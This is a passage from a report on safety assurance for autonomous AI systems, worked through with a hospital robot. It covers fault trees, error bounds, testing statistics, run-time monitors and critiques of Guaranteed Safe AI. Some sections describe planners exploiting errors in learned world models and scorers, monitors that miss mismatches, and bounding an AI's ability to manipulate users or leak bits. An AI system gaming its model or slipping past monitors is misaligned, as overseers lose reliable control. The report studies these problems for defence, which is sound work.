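Someone also has to define the conditions in which the system may operate, known as its operational design domain. Experts traditionally do this by hand early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which proposes a mathematical framework for deriving the domain from data alone.

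Such a method could help with the robot that never carried a full load while engineers logged its journeys. A domain derived from those logs would exclude full loads, so the engineers would know to test them first. The method would have to consider combinations as well as separate ranges, since a robot might have carried full loads and crossed wet floors, but never both at once. It also could not set limits on anything the robot doesn't record, such as wet floors if no sensor detects water.

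The York researchers are cautious about how much this will achieve. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based autonomous systems. They identify extensions to the usual methods that, used together, "may go some way" towards closing the gaps between these systems and conventional ones.

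### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Every model in this report depends on somebody having thought of the right dangers. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. One classical method is the fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two causes are independent and have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

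$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 p_2, \qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose the unwanted event is that the moving robot touches someone. This happens if a person steps out close in front of it AND it fails to stop in time. It fails to stop in time if the scanner misses the person OR the brakes fail. Assume the robot makes 100 journeys a day, and someone steps out close in front of it on one journey in 1,000, by day or night. Assume also that the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the brakes fail on two stops in 10,000.

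Now suppose the analysts forgot that the robot cannot stop in time when it carries a full load on a wet floor. The floor is wet on 5 per cent of journeys, and the robot is fully loaded on 5 per cent. The table shows how this omission affects the result.

| What the fault tree includes | Chance of failing to stop | Expected contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and brake faults only | 0.03 per cent | one in 91 years |
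| Also wet floor and full load, treated as independent | 0.28 per cent | one in 10 years |
| Also wet floor and full load, which always occur together | 5 per cent | nearly two a year |

The arithmetic in the first row is correct, and better data about scanners and brakes would not have changed the result much. The analysts missed a cause, and even after they added it, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 18 if they did not know that both conditions occur at night.

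Other methods look for failures that involve no broken part. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, such as a correct command given too late. *AV-SLAF* combines STPA with a tree of causes and applies both to self-driving vehicles in a port. The case study produced 84 pairs, each matching a limitation of the vehicle with a condition that could trigger it. For the hospital robot, one pair might be a scanner that cannot detect anything below knee height and a crawling toddler. The number of pairs indicates how much work such a list takes, but counting the hazards found cannot show how many were missed.

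### Can language models find the hazards?

Language models seem well suited to this work, since their training data describes many accidents and they can keep suggesting more. In a 2024 series on the blog of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), Kester Clegg explored whether these models know enough to reason about system failures as human analysts do. The last part attributed the problem essentially to GPT-4 not following its instructions. Current models follow instructions far better, so that result is probably out of date. General knowledge may still not be enough for a particular ward, because facts such as the pharmacy's delivery times may not be written down anywhere.

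More recent work gives the task to AI agents. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates unusual situations for safety assurance. It is intended to help developers, who have to argue that an autonomous system will stay safe throughout its working life even though they may know little about where it will operate when they design it. Even an unlikely scenario is useful, because engineers can run it in simulation, or add it to the model and check whether the proof still holds.

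Such tools are hard to evaluate. A natural test would be to give the same description of the corridor to a team of analysts and to a language model, then have independent experts assess both lists of hazards without knowing which was which. Suppose there are 50 real hazards, and the analysts find 45 while the model finds 40 and also makes 60 irrelevant suggestions. If an expert needs five minutes per suggestion, checking all 100 of the model's suggestions takes a little over eight hours, which may still be much faster than a workshop with several specialists.

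By that comparison, the analysts did better and the language model was cheaper. But if the two miss hazards independently, together they miss only about one of the 50. To get this benefit, the analysts should write their own list before they see the model's. A team that only crosses out mistakes in the model's draft will end up with at most 40 hazards, five fewer than it would have found on its own.

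A test also needs a way to find hazards that both sides missed. Experts can compare the two lists with later accident reports, or use a system whose faults they already know. If they pool the lists and treat the result as complete, they will overestimate the share of hazards each side found.

### Writing and maintaining the safety case

An assurance case has to connect the hazards to the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the robot stops in time with a full load". The evidence might be a set of brake tests, and the argument is the reasoning for why those tests support the claim.

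Lee and colleagues provide reusable templates for such cases. They also outline software that would help developers build a case, help regulators check it, and keep approved versions in a registry. They point out that traditional methods such as fault trees suit systems with precise specifications and known failure modes. But developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training it. If the hospital robot relies on another company's language model, that company may also update the model without notice after the engineers have assessed the robot.

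Software can help to detect such changes. *ACCESS Assurance Case Centric Engineering of Safety critical Systems* presents a tool that links an assurance case to the engineering documents behind it, such as design models and safety analyses, and evaluates the case automatically. Its main case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle. In the hospital, such a tool could mark the proof as out of date when a technician shortens the doors' opening time from two seconds to one, but only if the technician records the change.

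AI can also help write monitors, which check the assumptions while the system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that large AI models help turn formal properties into monitors, but that the safety of the running system should never depend on the AI model. For the robot, an AI system might write the few lines of code that sound an alarm when somebody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. Once engineers have verified that code, they can rely on it without having to trust the AI system that wrote it.

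Ma and colleagues suggest something similar for learned world models. The model passes its predictions and the uncertainty in them to a separate safety filter, which can accept, change or reject a proposed action. Before relying on a prediction, the system checks that its observations are recent, that the model applies to the present situation and that a backup action is still possible. A robot whose view of a doorway is two seconds old would fail the first check and should slow down.

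### Automated and manual steps

Engineers automated parts of this process before language models were useful for it. In HACMS, a compiler generated both the code that connected the quadcopter's tasks and a model of the system's architecture. Because both came from one source, they were less likely to be inconsistent. One tool then used assume-guarantee contracts to verify properties of the whole system, and another built assurance cases from the same architecture models.

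Some automatic verification is also routine in industry. Fisher and colleagues report that Facebook's Infer analysed the company's complete mobile apps in four hours and a single change in under ten minutes, so developers had to fix the problems it found before their changes could go in. To run this fast, Infer proved only simple properties, such as the absence of certain crashes. AI agents have since extended automation to much stronger properties, as in the xv6 proof.

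The manual steps are mostly those that connect the mathematics to a particular place and its people. In HACMS, people decided to leave out physical attacks and faulty hardware. Experts have usually written operational design domains, and the equations of a causal model depend on knowledge that perhaps only a cleaner has. AI can propose the exclusions, domains and equations, but somebody at the hospital still has to find out whether the floor is wet at night and decide whether one contact in ten years is acceptable.

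## How much uncertainty about the model remains?

Residual uncertainty is the doubt that remains, after all proofs, tests and reviews, about whether the model matches reality. Even if a proof checker has accepted the proof that the hospital's robot never hits anyone, and the staff have audited the model and measured what they could, the model may still be wrong about the corridor. The size of this uncertainty depends mainly on how often the corridor departs from the model and how long the robot runs.

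### From errors per step to a guarantee

Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for a probability instead of a time. At each step, whatever has happened so far, the corridor does something that the model rules out with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The first step therefore fits the model with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If it does, the second step also fits with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and so on, which gives

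$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps fit the model}) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If every step of a journey fits the model, the proof covers the journey, so the robot hits nobody. Over 10,000 steps, the probability that it hits nobody is at least 0.37 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, and at least 0.99 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. Dalrymple and colleagues use this calculation as a simple example of how a guarantee can reflect doubt about the model.

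The robot picks a speed ten times a second, so 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. The table shows the guarantee for longer periods.

| Time in operation | Steps | $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| One eight-hour shift | 288,000 | almost 0 | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| A year of daily shifts | 105 million | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.90 |

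A guarantee of 0.37 means that the robot has at most a 63 per cent chance of hitting somebody. The actual chance may be much lower, because most mismatches between the model and reality are probably harmless, such as a visitor at the far end of the corridor walking slightly faster than the model allows. But the proof does not cover the rest of the journey after a mismatch, so the calculation has to count every mismatch as a possible collision.

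The steps don't have to be independent, but the limit on $\varepsilon$ must hold whatever has happened before. Suppose the model leaves out wet floors, and a cleaner mops exactly once, at a random step out of 10,000. The chance of mopping at any given step is one in 10,000, yet a mismatch is certain by the end. If an engineer knows only the average rate per step, the safe bound is $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is zero here.

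A model with probabilities may itself predict some failures. If it puts the chance of failure within $n$ steps at $p$, then

$$P(\text{failure in reality}) \;\le\; p + n\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the result behind this for systems whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. If two such systems differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the probabilities of anything that happens within $n$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is never more than $n\varepsilon$. To see why, imagine the model and the corridor running side by side and agreeing as often as their probabilities permit. They part company with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and only journeys on which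 they have parted can end differently.

If the model gives a failure probability of 0.001 over 10,000 steps and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the bound is 0.011. Uncertainty about the model accounts for 0.01 of that, so better brakes would hardly improve the guarantee. No general formula can give a tighter bound from the same information, because Bian and Abate found systems that reach their limit exactly. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives another example.

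Bian and Abate warn that under a weaker definition of "differ by at most $\varepsilon$" in the literature, two systems can count as close and still have completely different outcomes after two steps. For example, suppose a robot's chance of skidding rises from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01 across 101 floor conditions, from dry to icy. Under a definition that counts two conditions as close whenever a chain of such small differences connects them, a model of the dry floor could count as accurate to within 0.01 for the icy one.

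Both bounds also rest on the assumptions that the number of steps is finite and that the limit on $\varepsilon$ holds in every situation the robot can reach and for every action its software may choose there. The other assumptions are that "contact" in the model means the same as contact in the corridor, that the proof is correct, and that the robot runs the software the engineers verified.

### Estimating the error rate from trials

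Engineers can try to measure $\varepsilon$ by comparing the model with real journeys. If the true rate of mismatches is $\varepsilon$, the probability that $N$ independent trials all fit the model is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, or about $e^{-N\varepsilon}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $N\varepsilon$ is about 3, which gives the earlier 95 per cent bound of $3/N$. A bound of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires about three million representative trials without a mismatch.

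The robot completes three million time steps in 83 hours, but steps a tenth of a second apart are hardly separate trials. An hour in an empty corridor at night contains 36,000 of them and provides evidence about little more than one situation. If a trial is instead one pass of a hidden doorway, and the robot makes 200 passes a day, three million trials take 41 years. A hundred robots would need five months, but only if their hospitals were alike.

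The most critical systems would need much more testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses aircraft, for which the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about $10^{-9}$ per hour. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without one is only about 50%. They would therefore have to test for about $10^9$ hours, or 115,000 years, which would still take more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines the same problem for self-driving cars, using the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements that would take an infeasible amount of testing to confirm.

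Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95 per cent confident from analysis that a system has no dangerous faults, $n$ hours without failure can support a claim about the next $10n$ hours. They suggest combining this with gradual deployment. A few machines might need assurance for only $10^5$ hours in their first year, which takes $10^4$ hours of testing, and each year's experience then supports the claim for the next year. In one example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the method reduced the fatality-free driving needed for a claim from 275 million miles to 69 million.

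For the hospital, a machine-checked proof could justify high prior confidence in the robot's software, but equally high confidence in the corridor model would have to come from audits and measurements.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent samples from unchanging conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, tested what happens when an assessor slightly doubts this assumption. They let the chance of a failure depend on the previous outcome, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As trials without a failure accumulated, this confidence first rose but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failures, such as a month of quiet nights in the corridor, can mean either that the system is reliable or that conditions have been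 unusually calm.

Salako and Muhammad also found that missing detail in the records can make a cautious analysis too optimistic. In one scenario, a car's safety monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the analysis doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions before confidence returns to 95 per cent. If the analysis does distinguish them, the monitor needs about 10 trillion, and with weaker prior evidence, no number of correct decisions would restore that confidence.

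### When trials stop being representative

A clean record is evidence of how safe the robot is in the conditions where it was tested. If the hospital opens a clinic next to the corridor, the old trials provide little evidence of how safe the robot will be among the new crowds. In their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can also become unreliable when conditions change, so an engineer can't rely on those estimates to detect the change. Updating the model causes a similar problem, because the studies in the survey show that an updated model can keep its skill at earlier tasks, but they don't show that previously safe behaviour remains safe.

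The robot's own planner can make trials unrepresentative even if the hospital stays the same, because it tends to choose actions that the model overrates. Wang and colleagues note that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans that a planner selects. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, relates this to the "optimizer's curse", in which a model tends to overestimate the highest-ranked candidate even if its errors average zero for every candidate.

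Suppose one manoeuvre in 10,000 looks safe only because of an error in the model. An engineer who tests manoeuvres at random will rarely find such a manoeuvre. A planner that draws 9,000 candidates independently has a 59 per cent chance of drawing at least one, and will choose it if the error also makes it look quickest.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in published neural world models. In one task, the planner had to steer through a door between two simulated rooms. It drew 300 candidate plans, kept the 30 that the model predicted would work best, drew new candidates similar to those, and repeated the process. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56 per cent of 148 problems. After 30 rounds they solved 39 per cent, and after 60 rounds 28 per cent, although the model predicted that the plans were getting better. None of the scores that Tian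 and colleagues computed from the model's predictions reliably separated the failing plans from the successful ones.

In this task, the bad plans exploited a fault in the training data, where some recorded positions didn't match the images. Tian and colleagues repaired the planner without correcting the data. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions differ from the inferred ones. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent.

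An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal such problems. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied learned scorers, which rate how good an outcome is and which a planner can exploit just as it can exploit a learned world model. One scorer was 88 per cent accurate on held-out test data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Another scorer's correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

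The effect is not universal. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that predictions were too optimistic by similar amounts for all of them. It found no evidence that adding a gradient-based search, which might be expected to find the model's errors, exploited them more than random sampling did.

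*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the other is actually better. The paper shows mathematically that, if the set of possible policies is large enough, a model that does not rate them all equally must either rank every pair correctly or be exploitable. Because two policies in the wrong order may be almost equally good, the paper also defines a version of exploitability that ignores small differences between them, and calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look before larger differences become possible.

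The value of $\varepsilon$ in the bounds must therefore hold for the situations the planner seeks out. Engineers can estimate it by running the trials with the finished planner in control. If they later give the planner more computing time, it may find errors in the model it missed before, so they would have to repeat the trials.

### Wrong numbers, missing variables and wrong structure

A corridor model may contain a wrong number, such as a braking rate of 1 metre per second per second when the true figure is 0.9. It may lack a variable, such as the weight of the load. Or its structure may be wrong, such as treating walking speed as fixed when nurses speed up to get past a slow robot. Engineers have good methods for handling wrong numbers, but the other two faults are harder to handle.

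If engineers don't know a probability exactly, they can give the verifier a range. Suppose the chance of a collision is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ each time the robot crosses the corridor. Over 10,000 crossings, the chance of at least one collision is then between 1 and 9.5 per cent. That range is narrow enough if the hospital accepts a 10 per cent risk, but if it accepts only 5 per cent, the engineers need more data to narrow it.

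An interval Markov decision process extends this to a whole model, in which the robot has a choice of actions and every probability has a range. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses such models and describes how a verifier can solve them efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. In effect, the verifier works backwards from the end of a journey, and in each state it uses whichever probabilities within the ranges make failure most likely.

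Giving each probability its own range can be too pessimistic when several probabilities have a common cause. Suppose the robot crosses two wet patches and veers into the wall if it slips on the first and grips on the second. The chance of slipping on each patch is between 0.1 and 0.3. With separate ranges, the worst case is a 0.3 chance of slipping on the first patch and 0.1 on the second, so the robot veers with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. But if both patches have the same floor and the same water, the two chances are equal, and the worst case is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) preserves such connections when learning a model from data, and obtains much tighter ranges than the usual method.

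A range can also express doubt about whether something is possible. If nobody knows whether people ever come out of the linen cupboard, the engineer can give that event a probability range from 0 to 0.001. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that ranges including zero make verification harder, but still feasible. However, this only works if the cupboard is already in the model. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* says that the models an interval process covers "differ only in their transition probabilities".

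Engineers can cover the other two faults by verifying the robot against several models with different variables and structures. One might include the load, and another the nurses' reactions to the robot. This protects against every fault that somebody has written into one of the models.

### Averaging over models or preparing for the worst

A Bayesian analysis of several models gives each a probability and averages their predictions. A Knightian analysis gives them no probabilities and requires the guarantee to hold for every model. If the collision rate per crossing is equally likely to be $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$, the average chance of a collision over 10,000 crossings is 5.3 per cent, while the worst case is 9.5 per cent. The average is the better estimate if the hospital has evidence that the two rates are equally likely. If those probabilities are a guess, the hospital may wrongly conclude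 that the risk is little more than 5 per cent.

Averaging can fail badly when none of the models is right. In the earlier theories about a hidden doorway, somebody steps out once in 100 passes, once in 1,000, or never. Suppose that nobody actually steps out in the morning, but somebody does on one pass in ten during afternoon visiting hours. If the robot works only mornings and makes 10,000 passes without meeting anyone, "never" has a probability of 99.995 per cent. The averaged prediction for the first afternoon is then that somebody will step out about once in 22 million passes, which is too low by a factor of more than two million and would be lower still after more mornings.

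*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a more cautious bound, which uses the most alarming plausible theory instead of the average. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, at every point in time,

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

Here $P(i \mid D)$ is the probability of theory $i$ given the data, and $P(i^*)$ is the true theory's probability before any data. If $P(i^*)$ is one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is 20,000 times the largest product in the numerator, so a product of one in a million gives a bound of 2 per cent. If the true theory is not among the candidates, $P(i^*)$ is zero and there is no bound.

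A worst-case analysis needs less from its model, which must allow whatever happens in reality but need not describe it accurately. If the model lets somebody step out of any doorway at any time, it covers visiting hours even if no engineer thought of them. This is the main advantage of over-approximation when people are involved. The analysis still fails if reality includes something that none of the models allows, such as a visitor on an electric scooter at 5 metres per second.

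### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a careful bound is part of an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the argument is flawed, $r$ the probability of an accident if the argument is sound, and $s$ the probability of an accident if it is flawed. The overall probability of an accident is then

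$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

A safety report gives only the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts that chance at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider even a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw rather optimistic, judging by how often journals would retract papers if all were closely scrutinised.

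Suppose the robot's proof gives a one in a million chance of contact per shift. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is inadequate, and an inadequate model would mean a contact every 1,000 shifts, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. Nobody can measure the 1 per cent or the 1 in 1,000 precisely, but when the proven risk is this small, even rough estimates of them can change the result.

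Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into inadequate theories, inadequate models and wrong calculations. Proof checkers almost eliminate calculation errors. But if the model has a 5 per cent chance of being inadequate and the calculation a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, removing every calculation error raises the chance of a sound argument only from 94 to 95 per cent. A second argument that doesn't depend on the same model, such as one based on low-speed crash tests, could help more.

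Automation can also increase uncertainty about the model by making very large models easy to write. If an AI system writes 1,000 modules, each with an independent probability of 0.999 of being faithful to the hospital, the chance that all are faithful is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. A team that writes 20 modules by hand, each faithful with an independent probability of 0.99, has about a 0.82 chance of getting them all right, even though each module is ten times as likely to be wrong.

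This comparison favours the small model too much if that model leaves out wet floors and full loads, because omissions can also make a model unfaithful. An error in a module may also be harmless, for instance if it only makes simulated people move faster than real people do. AI can also help with the review, and if reviewers and their tools find and correct 90 per cent of the faulty modules, the chance that all 1,000 are faithful rises to about 0.90. However, if the AI system misunderstood something basic about the ward, many modules may be wrong in the same way, and reviewers who share the misunderstanding will approve them.

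### Monitoring the model while the robot drives

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that people be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs. A run-time monitor compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings. If the two disagree, the monitor switches the system to a safe fallback, which for the corridor robot usually means stopping.

In the example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 10,000 steps, the chance of failure was at most 63 per cent. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of mismatches in time and the fallback always works, the effective error rate falls to $10^{-5}$ and the bound falls to $1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or 9.5 per cent. If the fallback fails in 5 per cent of the cases the monitor catches, the bound is 13.5 per cent.

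Engineers also need evidence that the monitor catches 90 per cent of mismatches. If it catches 29 out of 29 representative mismatches, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent. They can stage 29 mismatches in an afternoon, for example by having a colleague run down the corridor or letting a trolley roll loose. But the monitor may do worse with mismatches that nobody thought to stage.

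An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1 metre per second when a nurse comes round a corner 3 metres ahead, running towards it at 3 metres per second. The scanner immediately measures a speed above the model's limit, which triggers the alarm, and the robot brakes. It needs one second to stop, but the two meet after about 0.84 seconds. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a study with a real quadcopter showed that differences between predicted and observed behaviour can reveal unexpected forces, but not that the aircraft could always recover from them.

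Some mismatches between the model and the world produce no gap between prediction and observation until it is too late to respond. A robot moving at a steady speed on an icy floor goes exactly where the model predicts, and the first sign of trouble comes when it brakes. Wang and colleagues call this gap a residual and write that "small residuals are not proof of safety". A monitor also can't react to anything its sensors miss, such as a toddler below the scanner's beam. If the monitor and the planner use the same scanner, one fault can mislead both.

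A separate, simpler guard may help. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking in cars, which needs little more than a radar and a model of how the vehicle slows down. Engineers can assure such a guard thoroughly for a narrow set of conditions, but it may brake harshly or without need, and sudden braking can itself cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding an intermediate safety system that reacts earlier and more gently, so that the emergency system is needed less.

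Two monitors that each catch 90 per cent of mismatches would together catch 99 per cent if they failed independently, and the bound in the example would fall to 1 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity generally makes systems more reliable, but note that the benefit is hard to estimate in a particular case.

More sensitive monitors catch more mismatches but also raise more false alarms. If a monitor runs ten checks a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot would stop about every 17 minutes, and staff might respond by turning the monitor off. Stopping can also be unsafe. During a fire evacuation, a robot that detects unusual movement and stops in the corridor could block the beds being moved out of the ward.

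## Is the world too complex for this approach?

Some critics think that hospitals, human bodies and societies are too complicated for any world model to support a safety guarantee, even with AI's help. Andrew Dickson argued this at length in a 2024 essay. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued it more briefly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

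### Proofs and the physical world

Dickson first argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things such as a hospital. For example, engineers verified that the landing software for Perseverance, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the program. Dickson concludes that guarantees will at best cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

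This argument refutes the strongest claims for the approach. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". A proof about the corridor cannot achieve that, because it relies on a description of the floor, the brakes and the people, and the laws of physics do not guarantee that the description is right.

Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, pointed out that the specifications proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues may contain probabilities, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a model can be inexact without being wrong. The cap on people's walking speed is an example.

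Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They infer that if nobody can build an accurate enough model for some specification, presumably nobody can ensure that a system meets that specification.

That inference is too strong. Suppose the hospital runs its robot for a year with a staff member walking beside it. Anyone relying on the trial assumes that next year will be like this one, but nobody has to think of wet floors in advance, because the real floor gets wet during the trial. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Explicit assumptions are most valuable when conditions change, or when the tolerable accident rate is too low to confirm by trials.

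### Bodies, minds and societies

Dickson's second argument is that the most serious threats involve things nobody can simulate. Predicting what a new virus does to people could require a model of the whole body, and predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead voters could require a model of the voters. Worden, who supports using world models, agrees that they must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

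The usual reply is that a model "need not reproduce every detail of reality" (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). This helps only if a property that is simple enough to model is also worth proving.

The main test case is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA from a sequence the user enters. A malicious user might try to make part of a dangerous virus. Researchers have proposed several properties that such a machine could provably have, and these properties require very different models.

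| What the machine makes | What the model must cover | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except listed sequences | The machine | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| Only approved sequences | The machine | Whether the approvals are right |
| Nothing that could help a virus enter human cells | The machine and many protein interactions | Harm that does not involve a virus entering human cells |
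| Only sequences that are safe for people | The machine, human biology and how people use the DNA | Little, if the model is right |

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems would synthesise only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not yet know what much of the material in human cells does.

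In a comment under Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro replied that they had never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make any others. This guarantee is far more feasible, but also much weaker than the 2023 wording about designs.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If $W$ is the list of forbidden sequences, the property is roughly

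$$\text{the machine makes } x \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no } w \in W \text{ occurs in } x$$

Like the firewall rule, this one is about inputs and outputs, so it needs almost no world model. A verifier only has to show that a short search program works correctly on any DNA sequence, without going through all $4^{200}$ (about $10^{120}$) possible sequences of 200 letters.

The proof relies on whoever writes the list to identify the dangerous sequences. A dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass, and so might an altered version of a listed one. Allowing only approved sequences closes this gap but delays research. If laboratories design 1,000 new sequences a week and the board can review ten, one week's designs take almost two years to review.

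Either list also protects only against machines that have the check. Somebody could tamper with the hardware, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. Engineers would then need a model of physical attacks, which is harder to complete than a model of what can arrive through a network connection.

Ammann proposes a test to show that a virus cannot infect people. A verifier would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling only a tiny patch of membrane around them. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 5,000 on their surfaces, checking all 150,000 pairs would take far less work than simulating a body. The test overestimates the danger, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

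But it is sound only if the model never misses a way into the cell. If two viral proteins can act together, there are about 2.2 million further combinations to check. A toxin gene can also do harm without any virus. Ammann accepts that the full proposal, which includes a stock of antibodies against possible threats, is beyond current capabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much broader system that would accept useful sequences and verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease in general, so Dickson's objection applies in full. Proving narrower properties is worthwhile, but it avoids the difficult biology.

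For minds, Ammann concedes more. Language is so open-ended that the approach does not suit chatbots, and it also fits poorly where outcomes depend on what particular individuals do. To stop a powerful AI system from manipulating its users, Ammann would limit its choices instead of modelling human psychology. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the system can only give it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. With $k$ acceptable answers, it can convey up to

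$$\log_2(k+1) \text{ bits}$$

A route planner with 1,000 acceptable routes could therefore convey about 10 bits per journey. A reader of the post noted that response time could also carry information. The method could suit route planning, but it is little help with medical advice or letters, where almost every sentence has many acceptable versions.

### Starting conditions

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of the world. Dickson argues that nobody can measure that state completely enough for most of the threats that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

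Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact starting conditions. Suppose the robot's scanner locates a person to within 5 centimetres, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. After $t$ seconds, the person is within $0.05 + 1.5t$ metres of the measured position. That is 20 centimetres after a tenth of a second, but more than 15 metres after ten seconds, which is most of the corridor. The robot can tolerate this growing uncertainty because it measures again ten times a second and only has to be able to stop.

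Ammann describes a general version of this design. A capable controller runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead, and it repeats this check as the system runs. Dickson also objects that guarantees will hold only over short periods, but this matters much less if the system can keep renewing them.

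The design is unsuitable for systems dominated by chaotic dynamics, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every second, a forecast that is accurate to 1 metre after 20 seconds requires a starting measurement accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, and each further second doubles the precision needed. Ammann agrees that the design does not suit such systems.

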